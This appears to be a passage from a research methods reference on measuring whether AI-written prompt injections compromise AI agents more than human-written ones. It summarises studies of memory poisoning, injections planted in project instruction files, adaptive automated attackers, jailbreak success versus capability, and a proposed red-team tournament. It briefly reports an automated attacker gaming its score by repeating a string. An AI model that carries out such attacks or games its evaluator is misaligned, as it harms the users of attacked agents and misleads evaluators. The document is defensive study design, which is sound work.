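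*Hidden in Memory* (2026) found even larger differences for attacks that plant false information in an agent's long-term memory. Attacks with the same aim, expressed in five ways, succeeded in 3.3% to 95.8% of runs on Kimi K2.6 and 2.5% to 97.5% on GPT-5.4. Direct and urgent requests succeeded most often, and brief notes and indirect hints least often. On Claude Haiku 4.5, no wording succeeded in more than about a quarter of runs.

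In contrast, *GitInject* (2026) found no effect of wording in attacks on an AI tool that reviews software changes. Claude Opus 4.8 paraphrased two attacks ten times each. All the paraphrases worked when they were in a file of project instructions, and all failed when they were in the description of a proposed change.

These results are compatible because the paraphrases kept the goal and varied the phrasing and order, while the five wordings in *Hidden in Memory* differed in how directly they made the request. A small effect of style would also be hard to detect at rates of 0% and 100%. Both results suggest that if the attacks being compared differ in force or placement, that difference could easily hide any effect of AI authorship.

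Strict matching can hide a real effect, because directness, length and tidy formatting help make AI text recognizable. If researchers match all of these, they may find no gap and wrongly conclude that real AI-written attacks have no advantage. A second, looser comparison, in which each rewriter keeps the facts and the request but otherwise writes naturally, would show how much the strict version leaves out.

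### Checking that the match worked

People who don't know who wrote the texts should read both versions in each pair and state what each version asks for, what reasons it gives and how forceful it is. If their answers differ between the two versions, the researchers should fix or drop the pair. The readers should also rate each version's clarity and persuasiveness. Xu and colleagues had 18 such readers rate clarity, fluency, coherence, conciseness and overall quality.

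Chae and colleagues matched strictly, pairing two selections of story ingredients only if a judge's average ratings of them differed by no more than 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and by no more than one point on any single quality. They then tested whether the true source still affected the scores once labels were added. They found no significant effect, which suggests that the matching worked.

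When they repeated the test with research proposals, they had Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrite all the proposals before the judging to even out their style. Researchers could likewise have one uninvolved model rewrite both versions of each attack. If model-worded attacks still succeed more often after this step, the original rewrites probably differed in content.

Researchers should also measure how predictable each text is. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and the average surprise over a text of N words is

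−(1/N) × Σ log p(word | preceding words)

AI-written text usually has low perplexity, meaning that language models can predict it easily. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that models favor predictable text because it is familiar. If so, an agent might also give in more often to an attack that a person wrote in standard business phrases, and its weakness would be for familiar wording rather than for AI authorship.

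Adjusting the results for predictability and treating whatever remains as favoritism could remove part of the effect under study, because the model's rewriting makes the text more predictable. Greiner and Rubin warn of this general danger, called post-treatment bias. Reporting the gap both with and without the adjustment would be more honest, and adding some highly predictable human texts would be better still.

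Popov notes that since 2026, EU law has required AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way. Copying a message into plain text removes marks stored in the file, but not a pattern in the choice of words. A defender that could detect such a pattern could tell that an AI wrote the message, even in the condition with no author label.

Finally, the researchers should rewrite and label legitimate requests exactly as they do the attacks. The control requests in *PowerBench* served a similar purpose. Without them, the whole increase in refusals might have looked like a worry specific to AIs gaining power.

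### How many attempts are needed?

Suppose human-worded attacks succeed 5% of the time and researchers want to be able to detect an increase to 7%. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard formula for the number of independent attempts in each group:

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

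The first two numbers correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.07, the result is about 2,210 attempts per wording.

This assumes that every attempt uses a different attack. If researchers run each attack several times, the runs resemble one another, because a feeble pretext fails every time. The *intra-attack correlation*, ρ, measures the resemblance. It is 0 if two runs of the same attack are no more alike than runs of different attacks, and 1 if all runs of an attack end the same way. With n runs per attack, the required number of attempts grows by a factor called the design effect:

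design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

For ten runs per attack and ρ = 0.5, this is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The table shows how n affects the size of the experiment at the same ρ.

| Runs per attack | Design effect | Attempts per wording | Different attacks per wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,210 | 2,210 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3,315 | 1,658 |
| 5 | 3 | 6,630 | 1,326 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 12,155 | 1,216 |

Running each attack ten times instead of once reduces the number of attacks the researchers must write by less than half, but it increases the total number of runs more than fivefold. They will still need more than 1,105 attacks per wording (2,210 times ρ), no matter how many times they run each one.

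The value of 0.5 is a reasonable guess. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times on the same questions and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on a set of general assistant tasks. However, they measured whether answers were correct, not whether attacks succeeded. In the main results of *GitInject*, each attack worked in either all five runs or none, which suggests that ρ can be close to 1. Repeating an attack would then add almost no information.

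Mustahsan and colleagues also show that, for a fixed number of runs, using more tasks with fewer repeats gives a more precise average. In their example, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

The crossed design can do better than the table suggests, because every attack appears in both wordings. A weak pretext then lowers both rates and largely drops out of the difference. Rutterford and colleagues give a design effect for this situation as well:

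design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ − nη

Here η is the correlation between runs of the same attack in *different* wordings. If η is 0.4, ten runs per attack in each wording give a design effect of 1 + 4.5 − 4 = 1.5. The experiment would then need 3,315 attempts per wording from about 330 attacks, each in both wordings, which 20 people could realistically write. If wording changes which attacks succeed, η will be lower and the experiment will need more attacks.

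Including the labels and the two kinds of strategy doesn't multiply these totals, because the comparison of wordings uses all the runs. Testing for interactions takes many more attempts. Testing whether the effect of style is two points larger under one of two labels would take about four times as many attempts as testing for an overall effect of two points.

Researchers can replace the guesses with pilot data. Popov ran 484 pilot calls on a model from a company outside the main study, used the results to choose the number of repetitions, and registered the hypotheses in advance. The models in the main study were much more consistent than the pilot model, so attack researchers would do better to run the pilot on the defender they plan to test.

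### Is style part of the attack?

The most serious objection to the design is that an attack's style can't be changed without changing its content, because clear and confident prose makes the attack itself better. A well-written email makes the request easier to understand and the sender seem more competent. An agent that gives in to it more often may be responding to these qualities, as any reader would, rather than favoring AI.

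People seem to respond this way. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants chatted with a human operator and a language model that both posed as ordinary people. When the partners later made a request, 46% of participants complied with the model's and 18% with the human's. The study had only about 22 participants, and the model chose its own strategy as well as its wording. Still, an AI's bias toward AI can't explain any of this difference, because the targets were people.

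The best reply is to measure how people react to the same messages. Participants would play the assistant, with the same instructions and inbox as the agent, and decide whether to do what each message asks. Subtracting the people's authorship gap from the agent's then gives the estimate of favoritism. If AI wording raises the agent's compromise rate from 12% to 20% and the people's from 10% to 15% (invented figures), the excess is three percentage points.

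This is the approach Laurito and colleagues used for product descriptions, applied to actions. It requires a large sample here. If AI wording raised the rate from 5% to 7% in agents and left people at 5%, detecting the excess would take about 4,070 independent decisions in each of the four groups. With 20 emails per person, the study would need more than 400 participants, and probably many more, because one person's decisions resemble each other.

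The human baseline isn't conclusive either, because, as Laurito and colleagues concede, models might be better shoppers than people and detect real signs of quality that people miss. A defender might similarly find AI wording easier to process without favoring its author. Including legitimate requests helps only a little, since clearer wording would make the agent more likely to fulfill those too.

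The labels offer a better test. If AI wording works because it makes the agent think an AI is writing, stating the author should weaken its effect, because the agent no longer has to infer the author from the prose. If AI wording helps the attacker just as much under a human label as under no label, clarity or familiarity is a more likely explanation. The test works only if the agent believes the label, and it relies on one of the interactions that take many trials to measure.

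The objection matters for choosing a remedy, because reducing the agent's bias would help if favoritism causes the extra compromises, but not if the AI-written emails are better. A company that only wants to know whether AI-written attacks are more dangerous can mostly ignore the objection, since the extra compromises are real whatever their cause.

### What each pattern of results would mean

| Result | Most plausible explanation |
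|---|---|
| AI wording raises compromise in agents but not in people, and agents also fulfill more legitimate requests | Favoritism toward AI style, or easier processing of familiar text |
| AI wording raises compromise about equally in agents and people | Better writing |
| AI wording raises compromise, but agents fulfill no more legitimate requests | The wording makes a suspicious request look harmless |
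| AI-devised attacks succeed more often in either wording | Better strategy |
| An AI label raises compromise when the text is identical | Favoritism toward AI labels, if the labels imply equal authority |
| An AI label lowers compromise | A penalty for AI senders, as in *PowerBench* |
| No differences, with moderate compromise rates and narrow intervals | Any favoritism has little effect on these attacks |
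| No differences, with rates near 0% or 100% | None, because the test could not have shown a difference |

Several of these results could occur together. For example, if AI wording made attacks more likely to succeed and an AI label made them less likely to, a study that tested only honestly labeled messages could find no gap between AI and human authors and miss both effects.

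## How would a red-team tournament test the link?

In the crossed rewriting design, authors finish their attacks before they see how the defender responds. In a *red-team tournament*, people and AI systems attack the same agents with the organizers' permission. Each entrant is an *adaptive attacker*, who can revise the attack after seeing how the defender responds, as real attackers often can. This is closer to a real threat, but the effect of authorship is harder to isolate because human and AI entrants differ in skill, speed and persistence as well as in wording.

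### What adaptive attackers add

A fixed set of attacks can make a weak defender look secure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared AgentDojo's standard attack with an automated search. In the search, one language model proposes new versions of an attack, another scores the results, and the program builds on the most promising versions. The standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Against a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, the standard attack succeeded in 5% of scenarios and the search in 96%.

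Adaptive attacks can therefore raise a defender's compromise rate from near zero, where no difference between human and AI wording could show, but they don't always do so. In *AutoPI* (2026), the most successful automated attacker broke only 6 of 97 scenarios on Claude Haiku 5.5, and a fixed attack alone broke 4.

Entrants also bring more varied strategies than one research team would think of, which matters if AI wording helps some pretexts and not others. A tournament shows whether any advantage from AI wording lasts as people revise their messages. If AI wording only saves an attacker a few tries, AI-written messages would succeed much more often than human-written ones on the first attempt, but only slightly more often by the fortieth.

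### What existing comparisons of people and machines measured

The largest comparison uses data from Crucible, a public site where people try to make language models reveal secrets or break other rules. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users. Users eventually solved a given challenge in 69.5% of cases with automated approaches and 47.6% with manual ones. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded.

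The automated sessions' whole advantage could come from making more attempts. They averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual sessions averaged 8.0. If every attempt had a 1.97% chance of success, a session with 8 attempts would succeed at least once 15% of the time, and a session with 472 almost always would. The challenges varied too much in difficulty for these figures to be predictions, but they show how much extra attempts alone can raise the chance of success.

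Mulla and colleagues counted a case as "automated" when the timing, volume and content of the messages suggested that a script had sent them. A person, rather than an AI, could still have written the text. In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the user had also worked on the challenge by hand. Users chose when to automate, and those who can write such scripts may be better attackers in general.

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with an AI attacker on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the AI succeeded in 69%, with up to 800 queries for each. But this compares a crowd, sometimes of hundreds, with a single run of one program. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the AI.

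Repeated runs might have closed the gap. If each run independently had a 69% chance of breaking any given scenario, three runs per scenario would break about 97% of them. But if the search could never break the nine scenarios where it failed, more runs wouldn't help. Nasr and colleagues expect restarts to help a lot because results varied widely between runs.

The rules also differed. For a participant to succeed, the agent had to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, whereas the search only had to achieve the attacker's goal. A successful participant earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the message. This penalty for length is a particular problem for a study of authorship because it pushed people to write more tersely than they normally would.

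In newer comparisons, AI attackers do better than human ones. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces PIMiner, an AI attacker that keeps a written library of strategies that have worked. PIMiner compromised Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the first try in 6 of 21 test cases (28.6%), compared with an average of 1.0% for people in the 2026 public competition. However, the sample is small, PIMiner had practiced against the same model on other cases from the same benchmark, and the human average includes beginners.

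OpenAI's GPT-Red learned to attack by playing against defender models that were learning to block it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. That lead is hard to interpret because months of a person's experience are hard to compare with a large training run. Wang and colleagues describe GPT-Red's training budget as comparable to that of fine-tuning a frontier model.

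None of these experiments isolates authorship, because the strategy, wording and effort all changed along with the attacker. Strategy alone can matter a lot. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash PIMiner's library, the model's success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 14% to 52%. The same model wrote the attacks in both cases, so a preference for AI authors can't explain the 38-point increase. If AI entrants use better strategies, the effect of those strategies could easily be larger than any effect of their prose.

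### Stronger attackers win more often

An attacker's general ability relative to the defender's also matters. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The attacks were *jailbreaks*, in which a user tries to make a model break its safety rules, and each attacker had about 25 tries per request. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

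They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and converted test scores and success rates to log-odds:

logit(p) = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

For the typical target, their fitted curve is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

If the attacker and the target both score 50%, the predicted success rate is 31%. The predicted rate rises to 65% if the attacker scores 60% and the target scores 40%, and falls to 10% if those scores are reversed.

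Four early Llama models were exceptions to the curve. They resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. Jailbreaks also differ from injections, where the attacker is a third party and the agent may not recognize the request as harmful. Still, the same pattern could plausibly appear in a tournament, and it would look like favoritism. An AI entrant more capable than the defender would win often, and a mediocre human entrant would not, even if the defender had no preference about authors.

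Researchers can't just subtract this effect, because people have no comparable score. Panfilov and colleagues assumed a score of 89.8% for a human red-teamer when they forecast that people will become less effective against future models, but they tested no human attackers. A tournament should therefore include both weak and strong AI entrants. If only the highly capable ones beat people, capability is a better explanation than favoritism.

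### A tournament, step by step

The following rules are this reference's own proposal. Nobody has run such a tournament, and the numbers are only a starting point.

1. **Entrants.** Twenty people take part, some of them experienced red-teamers, and write under supervision without AI help. Twenty AI entrants compete with them: five models from different developers, each in four independent runs.
2. **Scenarios.** Every entrant attacks the same ten scenarios in random order, with the same facts about the company and the user's task, and sends plain-text emails.
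3. **Budget.** Each entrant sends 40 messages per scenario and continues after a success. The organizers record the time and money each entrant uses.
4. **Relay.** A program stands between the entrant and the defender. For each message, it draws at random whether to deliver the original or a rewrite by a separate model, which keeps the facts, arguments and request.
5. **Blinding.** Entrants see which actions the defender took, but not its written reply or which version it received.
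6. **Scoring.** Before the start, the organizers fix a list of harmful actions for a program to check.
7. **Replay.** In a second round, the organizers send every message, including the failures, in both versions to defenders that took no part in the first round.

The relay separates wording from the entrant's strategy. For human entrants, it turns human wording into AI wording. For AI entrants, it replaces one AI's wording with another's, which shows what rewriting does by itself. Suppose these are the compromise rates (invented figures):

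| Who wrote the message | Original | Rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6% | 8% |
| AI | 9% | 8% |

Rewriting raised the success of human messages by two points and lowered the success of AI messages by one. If rewriting does the same incidental damage to both, the effect of AI wording is

(8 − 6) − (8 − 9) = 3 points

The assumption could fail if a person's attack relies on an odd phrase that the rewriting model removes, and the estimate would then be too low. People should therefore also rewrite a random sample of the attacks for the replay round. Live human rewriting would be too slow for the first round.

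Under these rules, each kind of entrant sends 8,000 messages, about 4,000 per version. The crossed design needs about that many per group to detect a two-point excess over its human baseline. As in that design, using both versions offsets much of the effect of resemblance between related messages.

The human-written messages would be expensive. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven experts spent 144 hours designing injections and submitted 2,894 of them, at a cost of about $20,000. At that pace and price, 8,000 human messages would take about 400 hours and $55,000.

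Attackers can send the same number of messages but put in different amounts of effort. *AutoPI* reports that 100 attempts by its own attacker can be faster and cheaper than 10 by PIMiner, so it compares attackers at equal cost as well as at equal numbers of attempts. Tournament organizers should report both comparisons. They should also count practice before the start, because some AI entrants may arrive with strategies that took thousands of queries to find.

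Small differences in what the rules allow can greatly change how often attacks succeed. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, planted persuasive texts on copies of popular websites and counted how often agents clicked an attacker's link or button. In a controlled comparison using the same email task, GPT-OSS-120B clicked 46% of the buttons and 6% of the hyperlinks. Slightly tailoring the text to the user's task raised successful attacks on a calendar site from 7 to 39 out of 210. If AI entrants used more buttons or knew more about the task, the organizers could mistake either advantage for an effect of authorship.

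Some AI entrants may refuse to write attacks. Panfilov and colleagues removed the safety training from their attacking models by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples. If a tournament does not do this, it should report refusals separately from failed attacks. Otherwise, a model that refused to take part would count as a bad attacker.

Automatic scores can also be wrong. Nasr and colleagues trained an automated attacker that learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing useful about the defense. In their human competition, the automatic check also made mistakes, so participants could appeal to human judges. Judges in an authorship tournament should not know who wrote a message or which version the defender received.

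The replay round has a precedent. Zhang and colleagues pooled attacks from human experts and two automated attackers and sent all of them to six models. They were testing a defense that shows untrusted text to the model as an image, so they sensibly counted a scenario as broken if any attack worked. A study of authorship would need the results for each attack and each author, which the same procedure could produce.

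### How adaptation can distort the result

Attackers keep what works and drop what doesn't, so the attacks they send late in a tournament depend on how the organizers delivered the earlier ones. Suppose entrants can choose between two pretexts, with these success rates (invented figures):

| Pretext | Human wording | AI wording |
|---|---|---|
| An overdue invoice | 10% | 10% |
| A change in company policy | 4% | 20% |

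In a fixed set with equal numbers of each pretext, the human wording succeeds 7% of the time and the AI wording 15%.

Now suppose the organizers divide the entrants into two arms, and each arm's messages all use one wording. Entrants in the human-wording arm will settle on the invoice, which works 10% of the time for them. Those in the other arm will settle on the policy change, which works 20% of the time for them. The gap is now ten points, but the two arms are using different pretexts.

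With a random relay, entrants see the average for the two wordings, which is 10% for the invoice and 12% for the policy change. They shift toward the policy change, and the gap grows to 16 points. Across all three cases, the defender responds to each message the same way, and only the mix of attacks changes.

Separate arms can also hide an effect. Entrants whose wording works badly have a reason to keep searching until they find a pretext strong enough to compensate. Both arms might then end with the same success rate, and the organizers would wrongly conclude that wording doesn't matter.

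The random relay is still the better choice, because chance decides the wording of every message, including the late ones. The comparison between versions is fair for the messages entrants are sending at each point in the tournament, but it doesn't describe attacks in general. Organizers should therefore report the gap separately for each entrant's first message in a scenario, which no feedback from that scenario has shaped, and for later messages. If the gap grows, attackers are probably learning to exploit the wording.

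Zhang and colleagues handled a similar problem by testing three kinds of automated attack: attacks developed and delivered as text, the same attacks delivered as images, and attacks developed for image delivery. An authorship study could do the same with wording. A few entrants would work in only one wording, and the replay round would deliver their attacks in the other. If attacks work best in the wording in which entrants developed them, adaptation explains part of the gap.

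Replaying the messages doesn't undo this selection, because the pool still contains only what entrants chose to send. Replaying them does remove tricks that worked only on one defender, and it gives every message the same chance in both versions.

### Which model wrote the attack, and which model read it

Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks in their search. Without added defenses, the search broke 100% of the scenarios on both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and 75% on GPT-5 Mini. Since Llama did as badly as Gemini against attacks it hadn't written, Gemini's result might reflect either a weakness to its own prose or a general weakness to attacks. Results from only one attack-writing model can't separate the two.

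A matrix like Żatuchin's table of product choices can separate them. Several models each write attacks from the same briefs, every defender receives all the attacks, and each cell holds a compromise rate. Here is an invented example:

| Writer | Defender A | Defender B | Defender C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 13% | 20% | 30% |
| Model B | 6% | 19% | 26% |
| Model C | 4% | 14% | 27% |

Model A writes the best attacks, and defender C is the easiest to compromise. Success rates average 19.7% in the diagonal cells, where a model attacks itself, and 16.7% in the others, an own-model premium of three percentage points. The first row alone doesn't show this premium, because A's attacks succeed more often against C than against A itself.

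A premium could still arise because the defender favors its own style or because a model is good at guessing which arguments would persuade a copy of itself. To test the first explanation alone, researchers should have each model only rewrite the same set of finished attacks, so that the strategies are identical across rows. If compromise rates differ greatly between defenders, researchers should also repeat the calculation in log-odds, because a difference of three percentage points means much more at a rate of 4% than at 30%.

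Human writers can form another row, but that row has no cell on the diagonal. If every model's row beats the human row, the cause could be favoritism toward AI, or the models could simply write better. The matrix is therefore better for testing own-model preference than favoritism toward AI in general.

The closest existing data come from Panfilov and colleagues, who published success rates for each pair of attacker and target, with versions of many of the same models in both roles. Comparing pairs that used versions of the same model with the other pairs would be an easy first test. It would be rough, because each attacker adapted to each target and the researchers had altered the attackers to make them comply. The attacks were also jailbreaks rather than messages to an agent.

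Korgul and colleagues published a table that looks even more like the proposed matrix, with the same six models as rows and columns. But each row covers the attacks that succeeded on that model. The researchers built all 630 attacks from templates and used the same ones on every model, so no row represents a model that wrote attacks. The diagonal is blank because every attack in a model's row succeeded on that model by definition.

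The table shows how often attacks transfer between models. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues conclude that attackers can develop attacks against the most robust model and expect them to work on weaker ones.

Much of this asymmetry follows from how many attacks worked on each model: 80 on GPT-5 and 273 on DeepSeek-R1, with about 71 working on both. Those 71 are 89% of GPT-5's total and 26% of DeepSeek-R1's, so the two percentages in the table describe the same set of attacks. In both directions, attacks that worked on one model compromised the other at about twice its ordinary rate. The models share weaknesses, but the table can't show whether any of them is more vulnerable to text it wrote.

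### Safety, disclosure and consent

A tournament produces attacks that work, so it has to run where they can't do harm. Korgul and colleagues used cloned websites and synthetic data, and Wang and colleagues kept their attacks inside the simulated environments of public benchmarks. A purchasing agent in a tournament should have an invented employer, fake contracts and an email system that can't reach the internet. AI entrants need the same isolation as defenders, especially if the organizers have removed their safety training.

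The organizers should tell the companies whose models they use about the event in advance, as Nasr and colleagues did, and give them the successful attacks before publishing results. Researchers disagree about how much to publish. Zhang and colleagues printed attack templates so that others could reproduce their work, while Korgul and colleagues withheld ready-to-use attacks. For the authorship question, readers mostly need the rules, the success rates and the ratings of how well the versions matched. Other researchers could check the texts under an access agreement.

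Human entrants should be paid volunteers who know what the exercise is for, and the organizers should remove their names from the data. Entrants should agree beforehand that a program may rewrite their messages, even though they won't learn which ones. But if they know the study is about a preference for AI prose, some may start to imitate it. If an ethics board approves, the organizers could ask for consent to a general description, such as a study of how wording affects attacks, and explain the exact hypothesis afterward.

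An authorship study also needs more personal information than an ordinary security test. Zhang and colleagues kept only the attacks and collected nothing about the people who wrote them. A tournament would have to record at least each entrant's red-teaming experience and native language, because both could affect how they write and how often their attacks succeed. Entrants should consent separately to this collection and decide whether developers may use their messages to train future models.

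## What could a correlation between measured bias and compromise rate show?

Matched rewrites and tournaments test which attacks work against a given agent. A company choosing a model for its purchasing agent would instead want to know whether the model that most favors AI text is also the most vulnerable to AI-written attacks. Researchers could investigate this without changing any model by correlating bias toward AI text with compromise rate under AI-written attacks across many models. Such a study would need far more models than most evaluations include, and researchers could easily calculate the wrong correlation.

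### Across models or within one

An *across-model correlation* compares different models. It is positive if attackers more often compromise the models with stronger favoritism. A *within-model correlation* compares conditions for a single model, such as topics, system prompts (the agent's standing instructions) or individual messages. It is positive if attackers succeed more often in conditions where that model's favoritism is stronger.

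The two correlations can have opposite signs. Each cell in this invented example gives a model's favoritism score on one topic, in percentage points above the human baseline, followed by its compromise rate.

| Model | Travel | Invoices | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (oldest) | 5, 30% | 10, 32% | 15, 34% | 10, 32% |
| B | 20, 18% | 25, 20% | 30, 22% | 25, 20% |
| C (newest) | 35, 6% | 40, 8% | 45, 10% | 40, 8% |

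Within each model, the compromise rate rises two points for every five-point rise in bias, a correlation of +1. Across the models' averages, it falls 12 points for every 15-point rise in bias, a correlation of −1. A researcher who correlated all nine pairs together would get −0.88 and might conclude that favoritism protects agents. But perhaps the newer models just had better safety training, and favoritism still makes each model somewhat easier to compromise.

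Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of speed and accuracy. People who respond faster than others also tend to be more accurate, but each person makes more mistakes when hurrying.

In *INFUSE*, models that took more steps to do a task without an attack also had higher compromise rates (r ≈ 0.50), but within a single model, the number of steps had no relation to compromise (r ≈ 0.00 over 21,532 runs). The correlation across models is also uncertain because it rests on only about 15 models, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.81.

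Within-model correlations can also differ between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave small models a range of personas and checked whether more agreeable personas were more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. The correlation was +0.80 in Granite 3.3 2B and −0.29 in Yi 6B.

The across-model correlation matters to someone choosing a model, while the within-model correlation matters to someone who already has one and needs to know which topics require extra checks. The within-model correlation is probably also the better test for a model like Claude Sonnet 5.5, because Popov found that its label bias varies mostly from document to document.

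### Does a measured bias predict biased decisions?

The closest analogue to such a correlation concerns social class. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether models that associate certain Chilean surnames with high status also favor people with those surnames.

Eight models first spread 100 points of probability over the kinds of school and university that a person with a given surname might have attended. All eight put more probability on high-status institutions for elite surnames than for common ones. The gap ranged from 6 points in GPT-5.4 Nano (not statistically significant) to 62 in Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models then scored 192 invented people for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each person appeared once with an elite surname and once with a common one, and nothing else in the record changed.

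The surnames hardly affected these scores. In five models, the difference was demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, the margin Abdullah X had set in advance. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association but showed essentially no difference. The correlation between a model's association and its bias in decisions was 0.20 across the eight models (p = 0.63) and 0.07 across 80 combinations of model and surname pair.

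The Gemini result is good evidence that a model can have a strong measurable bias without acting on it. The correlation of 0.20 is much weaker evidence, because with eight models the 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to +0.79. Its sign also depends on the choice of scale. The correlation is 0.20 with raw score differences, which were largest in the two models whose differences were least precise, but about −0.19 with the standardized differences from the same study. If models barely differ in how they treat people, there is also little variation for any bias score to predict.

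Questionnaires have a similar problem. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' self-reported personality traits do not consistently predict their behavior in tasks. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found that, within individual models, higher self-ratings on several traits went with *less* of the corresponding behavior. A favoritism score based on choices between texts is at least closer to behavior than a self-rating.

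### The authorship gap is the outcome to predict

General obedience can raise an agent's compromise rate equally for AI-written and human-written attacks. If obedient agents also tend to pick AI text in preference tests, because polished prose easily sways them, measured bias will correlate with the overall compromise rate even though AI-written attacks have no advantage.

Favoritism is a difference in how a model treats AI and human text, so it should predict the authorship gap, which is the difference in compromise rate between AI and human text. A correlation with the overall compromise rate would be poor evidence that favoritism played a part in the compromises.

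A regression can estimate both links at once. In the following version, each observation is one attempt, in which attack *a* targets defender model *m*:

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂Bₘ + β₃(A × Bₘ) + uₘ + vₘA + wₐ + xₐA

The symbols mean the following:

- P is the probability that the attempt compromises the agent, and logit(P) is its log-odds.
- A is 1 if an AI worded the attack and 0 if a person did.
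- Bₘ is the model's favoritism score, rescaled so that the average model has 0 and one standard deviation equals 1.
- β₀ is the log-odds of success for a human-worded attack on a model with average bias.
- β₁ is the change in log-odds when an AI words the attack, again for a model with average bias.
- β₂ is the change in log-odds, for human-worded attacks, with each standard deviation of bias. General obedience would show up here.
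- β₃ is the key term. It is the amount by which the advantage of AI wording grows with each standard deviation of bias.
- uₘ is the model's general weakness to attacks, and vₘ is the part of its authorship gap that its bias doesn't explain.
- wₐ is the general strength of the attack, and xₐ is how much this particular attack gains from AI wording.

With invented values of −2 for β₀, 0.2 for β₁ and 0.3 for both β₂ and β₃, a typical attack would have these success rates:

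| Defender's bias | Human wording | AI wording | Authorship gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 9.1% | 8.3% | −0.8 |
| Average | 11.9% | 14.2% | 2.3 |
| One standard deviation above average | 15.4% | 23.1% | 7.7 |

If β₃ were zero, the gap would still grow from 1.8 percentage points in the less biased model to 2.8 in the more biased one, because the same change in log-odds changes a 15% rate by more percentage points than it changes a 9% rate. Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand whether to predict the gap in log-odds or in percentage points.

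Leaving out the term vₘ can make chance look like a finding, because the regression then treats thousands of attempts as independent evidence about β₃, when bias varies only between models. Social scientists make this mistake when they compare countries using surveys of individuals. Heisig and Schaeffer (2019), in *Why You Should Always Include a Random Slope for the Lower-Level Variable*, re-examined 30 such analyses covering 28 countries. Adding the missing term shrank the test statistic for the interaction by 42% on average. Some model evaluations already include terms of this kind. *DEPART* (2026), which covered seven models and 54 languages, let the effect of one predictor differ from model to model.

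The regression also treats the models as a sample from a wider population. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends treating them as a fixed set in ordinary evaluations, because researchers usually pick a few models on purpose and don't mean to generalize. That is reasonable for comparing three products, but it would not support a claim that favoritism predicts compromise in models generally.

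To answer the within-model question, researchers need a bias score for each model on each topic. They can split each score into the model's average and the topic's difference from that average, then multiply each part by A. This gives the regression two versions of β₃, one across models and one within them, which can have different signs, as in the example with models A, B and C.

### How many models would it take?

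The simplest version of the across-model test gives each model two numbers, a bias score and an authorship gap, and correlates them. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation *r* at the 5% significance level, the number of models needed is about

N = [(1.96 + 0.84) ÷ C]² + 3, where C = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between measured bias and compromise rate would take 29 models, and detecting one of 0.3 would take 85, given 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance level. A study of eight models could find a significant correlation at that level only if the observed value were above 0.71.

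These numbers assume perfect measurement. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between models:

reliability = true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

Imperfect reliability shrinks the correlation that researchers can expect to observe:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of bias × reliability of gap)

If the two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.5 × √0.42 = 0.32, and detecting it takes 73 models instead of 29.

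| True correlation | Reliability of bias | Reliability of gap | Expected correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 47 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.32 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 194 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 85 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.19 | 206 |

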